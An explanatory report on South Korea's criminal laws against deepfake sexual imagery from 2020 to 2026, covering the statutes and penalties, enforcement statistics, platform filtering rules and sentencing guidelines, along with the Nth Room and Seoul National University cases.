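# South Korea's laws against deepfake sexual imagery, 2020 to 2026

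## What counts as a digital sex crime in Korea, and who deals with it

Deepfake sexual imagery is a sexual image, video or sound recording made by editing or synthesising a real person's face, body or voice against that person's will. South Korea made it a specific crime in 2020. In 2024, after journalists and victims exposed Telegram chat rooms where members traded fakes of pupils, students and teachers, the National Assembly raised the penalties and made it a crime to possess or watch such material. *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제* (백 and 박, 2025), a study of Gyeonggi Province's response to these crimes, reports that the national support centre helped 1,807 victims of such fakes in 2024. Women and girls made up 97 percent of them, and 92 percent were under 30.

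### Fakes, secret filming and leaked images

Korean law has no general definition of a digital sex crime. Police, ministries and newspapers use the phrase for secret filming, sharing intimate images without consent, deepfake sexual imagery, the online exploitation of minors, and threats to publish any of this material. Most of these offences fall under two statutes. The Act on Special Cases Concerning the Punishment of Sexual Crimes (the Sexual Crimes Punishment Act) covers victims of any age. The Act on the Protection of Children and Youth Against Sex Offenses (the Youth Protection Act) covers victims under 19 and carries much heavier sentences.

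Fakes fall under Article 14-2 of the Sexual Crimes Punishment Act, where their legal name is "false video material". It is an offence to edit, synthesise or otherwise process a photograph, video or recording of someone's face, body or voice, against that person's will, into a form that could arouse sexual desire or shame. Distributing the result is also an offence, even if the person agreed to the editing and objected only to the distribution. The definition does not require the use of artificial intelligence or a realistic result. The researcher Han Min-kyung analysed 124 first-instance judgments and found that crude edits outnumbered sophisticated ones, according to a summary by 백 and 박. On this account, police and prosecutors who expect a convincing fake may not recognise a crude one as a crime.

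Article 14 of the same Act covers secret filming and the sharing of real intimate images. Secret filming means filming a person's body without consent. Sharing an intimate image without consent is a crime even if the person in it agreed to the filming or took the picture herself. Neither offence covers fakes, which are often made from ordinary clothed photographs. Article 14 also requires someone to film the body itself, so recording a video call off a screen does not qualify.

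Article 14-2 also has gaps. 백 and 박 conclude that it does not cover an offender who posts a woman's everyday photograph and personal details next to a stranger's sex video, so that viewers take her for the person in the video, because he has edited nothing. They think the article does not cover an image that a program generates without any original picture of the person it depicts, either. It is less clear whether judges would agree on this last point, and 백 and 박 want the legislature to settle it.

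If the victim is a minor, the Youth Protection Act may apply instead. Its key term is "child or youth sexual exploitation material". NCMEC's *Republic of Korea* (2024), a questionnaire that a law firm completed for the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, gives an English version of the definition, which covers sexual depictions of minors and of "persons or representations that can be obviously perceived as children or youth". The firm considered this wording broad enough to cover computer-generated images. Under the March 2024 text, protection ended on 1 January of the year in which a person turned 19, so some 18-year-olds were excluded. Under the current provisions, sentences differ greatly depending on which law applies.

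| Act | Article 14-2 or 14-3, Sexual Crimes Punishment Act | Article 11 or 11-2, Youth Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| Making | up to 7 years, or a fine of up to 50 million won | life, or at least 5 years |
| Distributing | up to 7 years, or a fine of up to 50 million won | at least 3 years |
| Distributing for profit | at least 3 years | at least 5 years |
| Buying, possessing or viewing | up to 3 years, or a fine of up to 30 million won | at least 1 year |
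| Using it to threaten the person shown | at least 1 year | at least 3 years |

Every entry in the right-hand column is a minimum sentence, and none allows a fine instead. The penalty therefore depends heavily on whether a fake of a 16-year-old counts as exploitation material or only as false video material.

### Hidden cameras and "acquaintance humiliation"

Image abuse was a political issue in Korea before AI played much part in it. Complaints to the police about hidden cameras, *molka* in Korean, rose from about 1,100 in 2010 to 6,800 in 2018, while courts jailed fewer than one in eleven of the people they tried for such filming between 2012 and 2017. In the spring of 2018, police quickly caught a woman who had secretly photographed a nude male model. Many women took the speed as proof that investigators could find an offender when the victim was a man. Police answered that the suspect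 was easy to identify because only a few people had been in the classroom. Monthly demonstrations followed in Seoul from May to October under the slogan "My life is not your porn", and organisers put the August turnout at 55,000 or more. The protesters wanted the authorities to find hidden cameras, regulate their sale and punish offenders properly. The dispute over whether the state took this kind of harm seriously later extended to deepfakes in much the same terms.

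Fakes were already circulating by then as "acquaintance humiliation" (*jiin neungyok*). The term dates from the mid-2010s and refers to taking a woman's selfies and posting them with sexually abusive comments, or in sexualised edited form, for other men to enjoy. The offender is someone she knows, such as a classmate, colleague or former friend. Perpetrators coined the term, and scholars whom 백 and 박 cite object that it describes the victim from the perpetrators' point of view. But it reflects two facts that the word "deepfake" obscures, that the practice is older than the technology and that the victim need not be famous.

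### Who does what

The National Police Agency divides investigations between cyber units and units for crimes against women and young people. As a rule of thumb, the cyber unit takes a case if investigators can confirm that the image was distributed, and the women and youth unit takes it if they cannot. Local stations do most of the investigating, but provincial headquarters take over when the victim is 13 or younger. Prosecutors decide whether to bring charges. Criminal courts try adults and some juveniles, and juvenile courts handle the other juveniles.

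Removing images is separate from prosecution and does not wait for a conviction. The national Digital Sex Crime Victim Support Centre opened on 30 April 2018, shortly before the first of the Seoul demonstrations. It belongs to the Women's Human Rights Institute of Korea, a public body under the Ministry of Gender Equality and Family. Its staff search for copies of an image, ask host sites to delete them, check whether the sites have done so, and ask again if not. They help victims preserve evidence for the police and refer them to counsellors, doctors and lawyers. They search for exploitation material involving minors without waiting for the victim to come forward. Regional centres now operate in all 17 provinces and major cities, but the help they can give varies considerably.

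When a site ignores the support centre, the centre can turn to the Korea Communications Standards Commission (KCSC), which reviews online content. The government reorganised the commission under a new name in 2025. Its staff first press the service to remove the content voluntarily. If the content meets the legal test, the commission issues a correction request, which asks the service to delete the content or close the user's account, or asks Korean internet providers to block access. The commission does not impose punishments. The Ministry of Gender Equality and Family runs victim policy, the Ministry of Justice drafts the criminal law, and the Ministry of Education handles schools.

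### The path of a case

A 17-year-old girl who learns that a sexual deepfake of her is circulating in a chat room can go to the support centre, the police or both. If she goes to the police, their rules require them in principle to update her legal representative, normally a parent, on the investigation. According to Kim's late 2024 article *Shades of Deepfake, Digital Sex Crimes and Minor Protection*, from the state-funded Korea Institute of Criminology and Justice, some minors drop the matter when they hear this. The official figures therefore miss some victims.

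If the victim goes ahead, the police record a case and look for whoever made or posted the fake. Once they identify and book a suspect, he counts as apprehended (*geomgeo*). English-language reports often translate this as "arrested", which is misleading because most of these suspects go home the same day. The police need a judge's warrant to hold a suspect in custody. They can end their part by referring the case to prosecutors, closing it without referral because the evidence does not support a charge, or suspending the investigation, usually because they cannot find the suspect. If they refer the case, the prosecutor may bring charges, decline to, or grant a suspended indictment, which means not charging the suspect even though the evidence would support it.

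What happens next depends on the suspect's age. If the maker of the fake is 25, he goes to a criminal court, and since his victim is 17, he may face the five-year minimum for producing exploitation material. If he is 16, the prosecutor can send him to the criminal court or to the juvenile court, where a judge can impose a protective disposition, such as education or probation, instead of a sentence. If he is 13, he cannot be guilty of a crime, so the police send him to the juvenile court, which can impose at most a protective disposition. Children under 10 face neither punishment nor protective dispositions.

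Xinhua's *S. Korea to lower minimum age of criminal responsibility to 13* (2026) lists lecture attendance, community service, short-term probation and, in severe cases, a juvenile reformatory among the dispositions, none of which leaves a criminal record. In practice, community service seems to start at 14, since a 2022 Justice Ministry bill to amend the Juvenile Act (법무부, *소년법 일부개정법률안*) would have opened it to 13-year-olds.

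That bill would also have lowered the age of criminal responsibility from 14 to 13, but the age did not change. Jung's *Gov't to lower age threshold for juvenile offenders in serious crimes* (2026) reports that officials decided in June 2026 to lower it for serious crimes only. On 8 December 2026 the justice ministry returned to the simpler plan, telling the cabinet that it would seek to lower the age to 13 for all crimes, which would be the first change since the 1950s. As part of its case, the ministry cited an 80 percent rise in offences by children of 13 or younger between 2021 and 2025, to 21,095, and an 85 percent rise in sex crimes among them (The Straits Times, *South Korea plans to lower age of criminal responsibility to 13*, 2026). These figures cover sex crimes of every kind, so they show little about deepfakes in particular. The vice justice minister expected most 13-year-olds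 to continue receiving rehabilitation measures and very few to be indicted (The Korea Times, *Justice ministry to lower minimum age of criminal responsibility by one year*, 2026). The age remains 14 until the National Assembly amends both the Criminal Act and the Juvenile Act.

### Why the figures seldom match

Korean statistics on deepfakes count different things, so they appear to contradict each other. The year 2023, the last before the Telegram scandal, is a convenient example because the numbers are small.

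| Article 14-2 in 2023 | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to the police | 180 | 백 and 박 |
| Cases in the annual crime statistics | 168 | 백 and 박 |
| Cases on which the police reached a decision | 144 | Kim |
| People apprehended | 120 | 백 and 박 |
| Cases that the police referred to prosecutors | 71 | Kim |
| Referrals with the suspect in detention | 2 | Kim |

Someone could accurately cite 120 apprehended suspects to show that police were diligent, or two in detention to show that they were negligent. The number of suspects also can't be converted into the number of cases, because one suspect can account for a dozen cases and one chat room can produce a dozen suspects. So the number of cases police solve, which is a separate series, may be higher or lower than the number of people they apprehend.

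The counts do not always fall from one stage to the next. In 2021 the police received 156 reports but recorded 259 cases. In 2024 they received 964 reports by 25 October but recorded only 550 cases in the whole year. 백 and 박 print both series without explaining why they differ. Classification is probably a large part of the reason. The annual crime statistics count false video material separately from exploitation material under the Youth Protection Act, which had 2,351 cases in 2024. A fake of a schoolgirl may be counted in the second category, while a police announcement about "deepfake sex crimes" may include it. Threats are also counted separately, so a case of blackmail using a fake can be missing from the Article 14-2 total. Comparing two years therefore requires checking whether both figures include the Youth Protection Act cases.

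Police figures are also confusing because they group suspects by decade of age, and the Korean term for "teens" covers everyone from 10 to 19. The group therefore includes children too young to be tried in a criminal court (those under 14), juveniles whose cases can go to either a juvenile or a criminal court, and 19-year-olds who are legally adults. Of the 411 suspects in this group whom police had apprehended by 25 October 2024, 78 were under 14.

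The support centre counts instances of harm, whether or not they involve a crime. In 2024 it recorded 16,833 instances among 10,305 people, because one person can suffer several kinds of harm. Its largest category, the fear that an image may spread, does not correspond to any offence. For fakes alone, it reports 1,384 instances that year but 1,807 people helped. The number of people could be higher because some victims' cases began earlier, though 백 and 박 do not say whether that is the reason. KCSC counts correction requests, and it made 23,107 about fakes in 2024. One video can appear at many web addresses and lead to many requests, so the total can rise because there are more fakes, because there are more copies of old ones, or because staff have searched harder.

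## 2019 to 2020: the Nth Room case and the first deepfake offence

South Korea's first law against deepfake sexual imagery came out of a scandal involving real images. Between 2018 and 2020, several men used Telegram, a messaging app run from abroad, to sell sexual pictures and videos that women and girls had made under threat. One of the men, Moon Hyung-wook, opened eight numbered chat rooms, so the press came to call the whole affair the "Nth Room" case. Cho Ju-bin, who called himself "Doctor", copied him from July 2019 in a chat room that became known as "Doctor's Room".

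Cho advertised part-time work, including modelling. When women who answered sent him pictures, he threatened to show the pictures to their families unless they sent more. Customers paid in cryptocurrency to enter Doctor's Room. Police put its membership at about 15,000, including free users. By April 2020 they had confirmed at least 103 victims, 26 of them minors.

Two female university students, working as Team Flame, began investigating the rooms in July 2019, and a trade newspaper ran the first press report that August. By early February 2020, police had apprehended 66 people, according to Lee Gwan-joo's *Telegram, Dark Web, Adult Sites, Webhard* (2020). Of these, 16 were room operators or accomplices and 50 had allegedly distributed or possessed exploitation material. Police had also set up a task force to work out how to trace Telegram users, since the company gave them no help. Most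 of the public learned of the case only in late March, when a broadcaster identified Cho. Police confirmed his identity the next day. More than 2.7 million people signed a petition about the case to the president's office.

The courts gave the ringleaders long prison sentences. Cho received 40 years in November 2020, and his sentence was 42 years by October 2021. Moon received 34 years in April 2021. Before the outcry, a court had sentenced the man who took over Moon's rooms to one year. By the end of 2020, police had apprehended more than 3,500 people over digital sex crimes of this kind and detained 245 of them.

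### How a petition about blackmail became a deepfake law

Little of this involved fakes, yet the first statute to come out of it was about fakes. This was mostly due to parliamentary procedure. In January 2020 campaigners posted a petition on the National Assembly's new petition website, calling for cooperation between Korean police and forces abroad, a specialised investigation unit with a manual for protecting victims, and strict sentencing standards. By 10 February it had become the first petition on the site to pass 100,000 signatures, as Kim Ga-yeon reported in *"Telegram n번방 Punishment" National Assembly Petition Surpasses 100,000 Signatures* (2020).

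The Speaker then split up the petition. Lee Ji-eun's *Kim Do-eup* (2020) gives the account of Kim Do-eup, an opposition member who took part in the review. The Speaker sent the demands about police cooperation and a specialised unit to two committees, which passed them on to ministries. Only the demand about sentencing reached the Legislation and Judiciary Committee, which deals with criminal law and responded by adding deepfakes to the Sexual Crimes Punishment Act.

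Before the amendment, Article 14 did not cover fakes, so prosecutors had to rely on defamation or obscenity law, according to Seongpil Cho's *Maximum 7 Years Imprisonment for Commercial Deepfake Pornographic Composites* (2020). Telegram was also a market for fakes, and the report on the February crackdown included a picture of a message there offering fakes of celebrities. But the amendment did not help the women whom Cho Ju-bin and Moon Hyung-wook blackmailed.

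Campaigners called the review hasty and complained that the Assembly had narrowed their petition to deepfakes. They cited Kim's question during the review, "Do we make laws just because a petition is submitted?" Kim replied that he had only been asking whether existing law already covered the conduct, and that he had supported the amendment once he had his answer. He said the committee had also strengthened the sentencing standards. Kim was right that the Assembly had not ignored the petition, but the campaigners had the better case on its substance, because the amendment set a maximum penalty for one new crime and left the sentencing guidelines for other digital sex crimes to a separate body, which adopted them nine months later.

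The dates also suggest that public anger over Cho did not produce the deepfake offence. The Assembly passed it on 5 March, the cabinet approved it on 17 March, and the government promulgated it on 24 March, the day police released Cho's name. It took effect on 25 June. The anger produced the next round of laws. Legislators filed five bills on digital sex crimes in the five days to 30 March, though Jeon's *Bills Are Flooding In* (2020) found the parties reluctant to hold a full session before the April general election. The laws on possession, blackmail and platforms did not come until May.

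### Article 14-2 as first enacted

The 2020 wording survives in the text of the Act in force in July 2022. It created separate offences of making and distributing.

The definition of making was the same as the present one, except that the maker also had to act "for the purpose of distribution". The Act defined distribution broadly to include selling, renting out, providing and publicly showing the material, so making a fake to send to one friend met the condition. The maximum penalty was five years in prison or a fine of 50 million won.

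Distributing a fake, a copy of one, or a copy of a copy carried the same maximum penalty as making one. For distribution, prosecutors did not have to prove any purpose, and someone who forwarded a fake made by a stranger was as liable as the person who made it.

Anyone who distributed a fake online for profit faced up to seven years in prison, with no option of a fine. The statute applied this higher maximum only to distribution, although Oh's *Face Synthesis 'Deepfake' Video Crimes Punishable by Up to 5 Years Imprisonment* (2020), a report of the Justice Ministry's announcement, describes it as covering production for profit too. Someone who made fakes for sale but had not yet delivered any faced the ordinary maximum of five years. In May 2020 the Assembly added a paragraph that raised the maximum by half for habitual offenders. Attempts were also punishable.

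When the Assembly chose these penalties, they were close to those for secret filming. Secret filming then carried up to five years in prison, and distributing the footage for profit carried up to seven. The Assembly's second round of amendments, which took effect on 19 May 2020, raised the penalties for real images but not for fakes.

| Act | Fakes (Article 14-2) | Filmed images (Articles 14 and 14-3, from 19 May 2020) |
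|---|---|---|
| Making | up to 5 years or 50 million won, if for distribution | up to 7 years or 50 million won |
| Distributing | up to 5 years or 50 million won | up to 7 years or 50 million won |
| Distributing online for profit | up to 7 years | at least 3 years |
| Buying, possessing, storing or viewing | no offence | up to 3 years or 30 million won |
| Using it to threaten someone | no specific offence | at least 1 year |

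### The people it left out

A man who made fakes of a colleague and kept them for himself committed no crime under Article 14-2, however many he made. The purpose requirement also made it harder to convict some men who did mean to share their fakes. A folder of fakes on a phone was good evidence that its owner had made them, but unless police also found a message offering the images or membership in a room that traded them, the prosecutor had little evidence of purpose. Legislators treated the spread of a fake as the harm and its creation as a step towards it, which fits the article's official English title, "Distribution of False Video Products" (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2020).

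One argument for that view is that a law against private making reaches into what a person does alone on his own computer, and if nobody else sees the result, the person depicted may never know. But she cannot know whether he will keep it private, and once he has made the fake he can publish it with one click. Legislators also did not apply this reasoning to hidden cameras, since the offence of secret filming had never required a purpose of distribution.

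The article did not cover viewers either. From 19 May 2020, a person could go to prison for up to three years for watching a hidden-camera video, but watching a deepfake of the same woman was not an offence. Lack of time seems an unlikely reason for the gap, because the Act that created the possession offence for filmed images also amended Article 14-2, the deepfake article, adding only a paragraph on habitual offenders.

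A police official gave a plausible reason in Asia Business Daily's *Ex-Girlfriend and Unspecified Women's Sexual Exploitation 'Deepfake' Viewers Cannot Be Punished* (2022). The official thought there had been a consensus on punishing more people, and more severely, where the victims were children, but too little discussion of deepfakes. The official also said that most viewers claimed they could not tell the videos were fake. This is an odd defence, because a viewer who took the video for real footage filmed without consent thought he was committing a more serious offence. But it does point to a difficulty for any viewing offence, which is proving what the viewer knew about the video.

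Article 14-2 did not make buying an offence, so a customer who paid for a ready-made fake was in the same position as a viewer. Someone who ordered a new one could still be liable, and police listed people who commissioned fakes among their targets in a late 2020 crackdown, which Asia Business Daily also covered. Korea's general criminal law punishes inducing a crime in the same way as committing it, and a maker who works to order does intend to provide the result to somebody. Police could therefore pursue a client who sent in a photograph of his neighbour, if they could identify the client.

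The Youth Protection Act closed several of these gaps if the person depicted was a minor and the fake counted as exploitation material. Adult victims had no such fallback. Blackmail is the strangest omission, given that the Nth Room case itself involved blackmail. Article 14-3, which the Assembly wrote in response to that case, set a minimum of one year in prison for threatening someone with a sexual image, but it covered only filmed material and copies of it. Threatening someone with a fake fell under the ordinary law on threats, which allows a fine.

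### Platforms and the dispute over filtering

On 20 May 2020, in the last session of its term, the Assembly amended the Network Act, which governs online services (Digital Policy Alert, *Adopted amendment to Network Act including content moderation requirements*). A companion amendment changed the Telecommunications Business Act, and the two amendments became known as the "Nth Room prevention law". Unlike the possession offence, they covered fakes from the start, alongside secretly filmed images and exploitation material.

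According to the legal questionnaire that NCMEC published, an online service must delete such material as soon as it knows about it, whether its own staff found it or someone reported it. Larger services, those with at least one billion won in annual sales or an average of 100,000 daily users, must also take technical measures to stop the material circulating and appoint someone responsible for this. A company that deliberately fails to delete the material can be fined up to 3 percent of its sales, and the authorities can suspend or close its business. Individuals risk up to three years in prison or a fine of 100 million won. The questionnaire identified no duty to pass reports on to the police, so a service could comply fully by deleting a fake, even if nobody looked for its maker.

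The technical measures include a reporting function, limits on searches that lead to illegal material, and a filter. The filter compares uploads with a database of items that KCSC has already judged illegal, and blocks matches. Services must also report each year to the Korea Communications Commission, a regulator separate from KCSC, on the complaints they received and what they removed. On 8 December 2020, the government introduced a form that victims and organisations can use to request deletion. They must identify where the material is, with a web address and screenshot if possible, or otherwise with search terms.

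The filter set off a dispute while the bills were still in committee, as Jo's *Telegram Can't Be Caught, Only Slapping KakaoTalk* (2020) described. Naver and Kakao, the country's dominant portal and messaging companies, objected that the state was turning them into censors of their own users. The Korea Startup Forum complained of "private censorship" and a rushed process. Small companies had particular reason to worry because the bill left the list of covered services to a later decree, which might include games or shopping apps with a chat function.

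Park Kyung-shin, a law professor at Korea University and a director of the civil liberties group Open Net, attacked the bill as a messenger surveillance law of doubtful constitutionality. He objected that it required companies to prevent distribution, under threat of prison, without giving them a specific standard for doing so. Companies in that position will probably delete too much, because they risk prison for failing to prevent distribution but not for removing lawful images.

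The Korea Communications Commission answered that the law did not apply to private conversations. Park replied that the Nth Room operators had shared their material in private chat rooms, so a law that exempted such rooms could not prevent another Nth Room. Industry figures doubted the commission's assurance because prosecutors, not the commission, would interpret the criminal provisions.

The science and ICT minister, Choi Ki-young, conceded that the law was difficult at present to enforce against foreign companies such as Telegram. Domestic companies called this reverse discrimination, since they would bear the costs of a scandal that had taken place on Telegram. The commission replied that weak powers over foreign companies did not justify neglecting illegal material everywhere else. It promised investigations and sanctions abroad, and rewards for people who reported crimes in private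 rooms.

The commission's answer is partly reasonable, because victims suffer from reposts on open websites and forums, sometimes for years, and a filter that recognises a known video can spare them some of this harm. But the assurance on privacy was also an admission that the filter would be less effective. If the filter stays out of private chats, it misses the rooms that prompted the law, and if it enters them, Park's constitutional objection becomes much stronger. KCSC was also slow to approach Telegram, and did not ask whether the company would cooperate until October 2022, according to Asia Business Daily's *Despite Experiencing the 'N번방' Case, 방심위 Failed to Seek Cooperation from Telegram* (2024).

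The filter had a further weakness against deepfakes that got little attention in 2020. It recognises only copies of images already in its database. If a pupil makes a new fake of a girl in his class, the filter cannot block it until someone has found it, reported it and waited for a ruling, and by then the class has seen it.

### The sentencing guidelines of 2021

On 7 December 2020 the Sentencing Commission, which sits under the Supreme Court, adopted the guidelines on digital sex crimes that campaigners had sought. They applied from 1 January 2021 and cover only defendants aged 19 or over. Each offence has a basic sentencing range, a lower one for cases with mitigating factors and a higher one for aggravated cases. The ranges are advisory, but a judge who departs from them has to explain why.

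| Offence | Mitigated | Basic | Aggravated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making or distributing a fake | up to 8 months | 6 months to 1 year 6 months | 10 months to 2 years 6 months |
| Distributing a fake for profit | 4 months to 1 year 4 months | 1 year to 2 years 6 months | 1 year 6 months to 4 years |
| Distributing a filmed image | 4 months to 1 year 4 months | 1 year to 2 years 6 months | 1 year 6 months to 4 years |
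| Distributing a filmed image for profit | 1 year 6 months to 4 years | 2 years 6 months to 6 years | 4 to 8 years |
| Possessing or viewing a filmed image | up to 8 months | 6 months to 1 year | 10 months to 2 years |
| Making exploitation material | 2 years 6 months to 6 years | 5 to 9 years | 7 to 13 years |

The sentencing range for selling fakes is the same as the range for giving away a filmed image. For adult offenders, the ranges for making and posting a fake and for watching a hidden-camera video both started at six months. The commission had to work within the maximums that the Assembly had set, so the lower ranges for fakes largely follow from the gap between those maximums that opened in May 2020.

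Aggravating factors in the sentencing guidelines include an edit that is very hard to recognise as one, a motive of revenge or hatred, and the targeting of many people. Another is sending a highly degrading fake of an identifiable victim to people close to her, such as classmates, teachers or colleagues. Mitigating factors include that the content is hard to make out, that the offender deleted the fake before it spread or made a costly effort to retrieve it, and that the victim does not want him punished. Under the guidelines, judges must disregard a victim's forgiveness if the offender or someone acting for him pressured or deceived her into giving it.

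Judges apply a separate test to decide whether the offender goes to prison. The guidelines recommend a suspended sentence where at least two major factors favour the offender and none count against him, or where the favourable ones outnumber the others by two. Major favourable factors include a clean record, the victim's forgiveness and steps to contain the damage. An adult with a clean record who made a fake of one woman and deleted it before anyone saw it would therefore normally get a suspended sentence. He could not rely on his clean record if he had targeted many women or offended over a long period. The basic ranges for fakes all end below three years, the longest term that a Korean court may suspend, so judges could keep most first offenders out of prison.

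### Undercover police, for child victims only

Team Flame had gathered its evidence by entering the rooms. Korean police had no clear statutory authority to do the same under a false identity, and officers who tried it risked having a court throw out the evidence as entrapment. An amendment to the Youth Protection Act, in force from September 2021, allowed officers to hide that they were police and approach suspects online with a senior officer's approval. With a court's permission, they could also use false identity documents and, where the investigation required it, buy or handle illegal material.

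These powers mattered because asking Telegram who ran a room did not work. But they applied only to sexual offences against children and teenagers, so an officer could not use a false name to enter a room devoted to fakes of university students. 백 and 박 date the extension to adult victims to the amendments of late 2024. In 2021, police suspended 66 of the 228 Article 14-2 investigations they dealt with, or 29 percent, compared with 8 percent for digital sex crimes as a whole, according to figures that NRC, a state council of research institutes, published from police statistics.

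## 2020 to mid-2024: how the first law was enforced

Police recorded 31 cases of making or distributing fakes in 2020, when the offence existed for only half the year. 백 and 박 compile the later figures from the police, the support centre and KCSC.

| Fakes only | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to the police | not given | 156 | 160 | 180 |
| Cases in the annual crime statistics | 31 | 259 | 170 | 168 |
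| People apprehended | not given | 78 | 85 | 120 |
| Of these, aged 10 to 19 | not given | 51 | 52 | 91 |
| Instances of harm at the support centre | 349 | 176 | 212 | 423 |
| KCSC correction requests | 473 | 1,913 | 3,574 | 7,187 |

Reports to the police rose by only 15 percent between 2021 and 2023, while KCSC's correction requests almost quadrupled. By 2023 deepfakes made up 10.7 percent of KCSC's requests about digital sex crimes, but only 1 percent of the digital sex crimes that police recorded. Duplicate copies explain some of the gap. Much of the rest is probably due to who appears in the videos. The US security firm Security Hero found that South Korean singers and actresses made up more than half of the people shown in deepfake pornography worldwide in 2023, according to AP's *In South Korea, deepfake porn wrecks women's lives and deepens gender conflict*. KCSC can act on a website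 of such videos whether or not the people shown complain, whereas a police case normally begins when a victim reports the crime.

Correction requests are also a weak measure of how much material was removed. *Only 2% of illegal obscene materials deleted*, a May 2024 Asia Business Daily article, put the share actually deleted at 2%. Even a successful request may only block access to a foreign site from within Korea, leaving the material available elsewhere.

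The number of reports held steady, but more of the victims were teenagers. The Korea Herald's *Police: Six in 10 victims of deepfake sexual crimes are minors* gives police data on 527 victims from 2021 to 2023, of whom 315 were teenagers. The number of teenage victims rose from 53 in 2021 to 181 in 2023. Police records therefore showed the problem in schools well before the summer of 2024. In the first seven months of 2024, police received 297 reports and booked 178 suspects, and KCSC received nearly 6,500 requests to deal with sexual deepfakes, four times as many as in the same months of 2023.

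Those last figures come from *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes* (Gong, 2024), a report for the US broadcaster NPR, which also gives the clearance rate. In 2023 police found a suspect in 48 percent of cases involving fakes, far below the rate for other digital sex crimes. They suspended 38.2 percent of their Article 14-2 investigations that year, compared with 10.9 percent for digital sex crimes as a whole. The suspension rate for Article 14-2 cases had risen from 29 percent in 2021.

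The comparison is a little unfair to the police, because in other digital sex crimes they often have a suspect from the start. A bystander can catch a man filming on an escalator, and a woman whose intimate video appears online can usually name the former boyfriend who had it. A deepfake victim may have no idea who made the image, because anyone can make one from a public profile picture.

### The 87 defendants

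The best-known court figures come from the office of Kim Nam-hee, a member of the National Assembly, which compiled them from Supreme Court data. Between 25 June 2020 and 30 June 2024, prosecutors indicted 87 people for deepfake offences. Courts sent 24 of them, less than a third, to prison. Another 52, nearly 60 percent, avoided prison. Courts gave 34 of these a suspended prison sentence, fined 14, acquitted two, and found two guilty but deferred sentencing.

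These outcomes add up to only 76 people. Neither 백 and 박 nor AP says what happened to the other 11, who may have been sent to juvenile court or still been awaiting judgment. Excluding them raises the share sent to prison from 28 to 32 percent.

The larger omission from the figures from Kim's office is teenagers. Police apprehended 283 people between 2021 and 2023, and 194 of them were between 10 and 19 years old. The other 89 were 20 or over, close to the number of people prosecutors indicted in four years. The two groups can't be identical, but the figures evidently describe how adults were treated and include little about what happened to most of the people police caught. They also leave out the cases prosecutors dropped, the length of each sentence, and any other crimes for which the defendant was on trial. Those other crimes matter because a man who also blackmailed or secretly filmed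 his victim is more likely to go to prison, whatever the court thinks of the fakes.

백 and 박 summarise two studies of first-instance judgments. Han Min-kyung's study covered 124 judgments against 129 defendants, all of them men. Courts suspended the sentences of 48.8 percent and imprisoned 22 percent. Cho Hye-min's study, published in 2025, covered 152 judgments and found suspended sentences for 47.2 percent and prison for 42.8 percent. The suspended shares are almost the same, and close to the "about half" that the broadcaster MBC found in its own analysis. The prison shares differ, probably because the samples do. Cho included cases in which courts convicted under other laws, which account for about one offender in nine.

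Courts gave prison terms to 24 of 87 defendants. This was not unusually lenient for Korean image crime, since courts had jailed a much smaller share of secret filmers a few years earlier. But victims were not comparing their cases with those, and the judges' reasons for leniency did little to persuade them.

Judges mostly cited remorse and the lack of a criminal record, according to AP. Cho likewise found that a clean record seemed to matter more to judges than anything about the victim, an approach the sentencing guidelines encouraged. But young men who make fakes of classmates mostly have clean records, so this factor does little to separate the less serious offenders from the worse ones. Chang Da-hye, a criminologist at the Korea Institute of Criminology and Justice, told Gong that another reason was that many judges think a fake does less damage than sexual violence involving physical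 contact, though they would not say so openly in a judgment.

### The Seoul National University case

In the summer of 2021, a 27-year-old former Seoul National University student who uses the pseudonym Ruma began receiving fake sexual images of herself on Telegram. The anonymous sender knew personal details about her, showed her that dozens of people in a chat room had seen the images, and taunted her that the police would never find him. She told CNN (2025) that officers promised to ask Telegram for the user's details but warned her that the company was notorious for not sharing them. They told her to file a report and keep taking screenshots, according to a September 2024 news report republished by NZCity.

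Other women from the university were being targeted in the same way. They filed complaints at three police stations in Seoul and one in Sejong. Each station treated its complaint as a separate case, and all four suspended their investigations because they could not identify a suspect. One woman received notice of the suspension after six months.

Once the women found one another, they could compare several sets of evidence, which no single police station had. The fakes used their profile pictures from the messaging app KakaoTalk, including some they had since deleted, so the women concluded that the sender had probably known them for a long time. They pooled their saved contacts and found one man they all had in common. Asia Business Daily's *Seoul National University Version of 'N-bunbang' Exposed* describes what followed. The police dismissed the case against him, saying they had no leads.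 The district prosecutors rejected the women's objection, and the high prosecutors' office rejected their appeal. The women then petitioned the Seoul High Court to order a trial, and the court granted the petition, as judges do in only about 1 percent of such cases.

This man and the ringleader were different graduates, though early press accounts conflated the petition with the ringleader's arrest. In February 2025 the trial court acquitted this man for lack of evidence, as Asia Business Daily's *'Seoul National University N-bunbang' Accomplice in 20s Gets Reduced Sentence* reported. The women's reasoning was a good way to narrow a search, but it was not proof, and the refusal to charge him looks more defensible now than it did in 2024. The failure to compare four similar complaints is harder to defend.

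The arrest instead resulted from undercover work by Won Eun-ji, one of the two students who had investigated the Nth Room as Team Flame. The women had gone to her around 2022. A male friend who was already a member helped her enter the Telegram group, where she posed as a man in his thirties whose wife worked at the university. She spent more than a year gaining the ringleader's trust. He wanted members to share images of women they knew. Won was unwilling to do this and sent photographs of underwear instead. When he became fixated on these, she offered him the underwear itself.

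In December 2023 the National Investigation Headquarters, which oversees criminal investigations nationwide, ordered officers to reopen the complaints, and the cyber unit of the Seoul Metropolitan Police took them over. Won and the detectives arranged for the suspect to collect a package from a toilet on the campus, where security cameras would film whoever came. They repeated the delivery twice to be sure they had the right man. At the third delivery, on 3 April 2024, officers confronted the man who came, Won sent the suspect a message, and the man's phone sounded.

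He was a 40-year-old graduate surnamed Park. Police also arrested Kang, a 31-year-old graduate of the university's law school. The two met online. According to Asia Business Daily's *Two Seoul National University Alumni Arrested and Sent to Prosecution*, Kang supplied fakes and the victims' personal details. Park posted them in some 20 chat rooms, which people could enter only with a link from him, and sent messages to the victims. Police attributed about 100 fakes and 1,700 acts of distribution to Park, and eventually counted 61 victims, 12 of them from the university. They also referred three other men to prosecutors for passing the material on or making fakes of their own acquaintances.

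### Ten years, then nine

A 28-year-old accomplice, also surnamed Park, was the first of the group to be sentenced. In August 2024 the Seoul Central District Court gave him five years for producing about 400 fakes and distributing about 1,700, according to Yonhap's *Deepfake crime suspect gets 5-year sentence*. Prosecutors had charged him as a habitual offender, so he faced up to seven and a half years.

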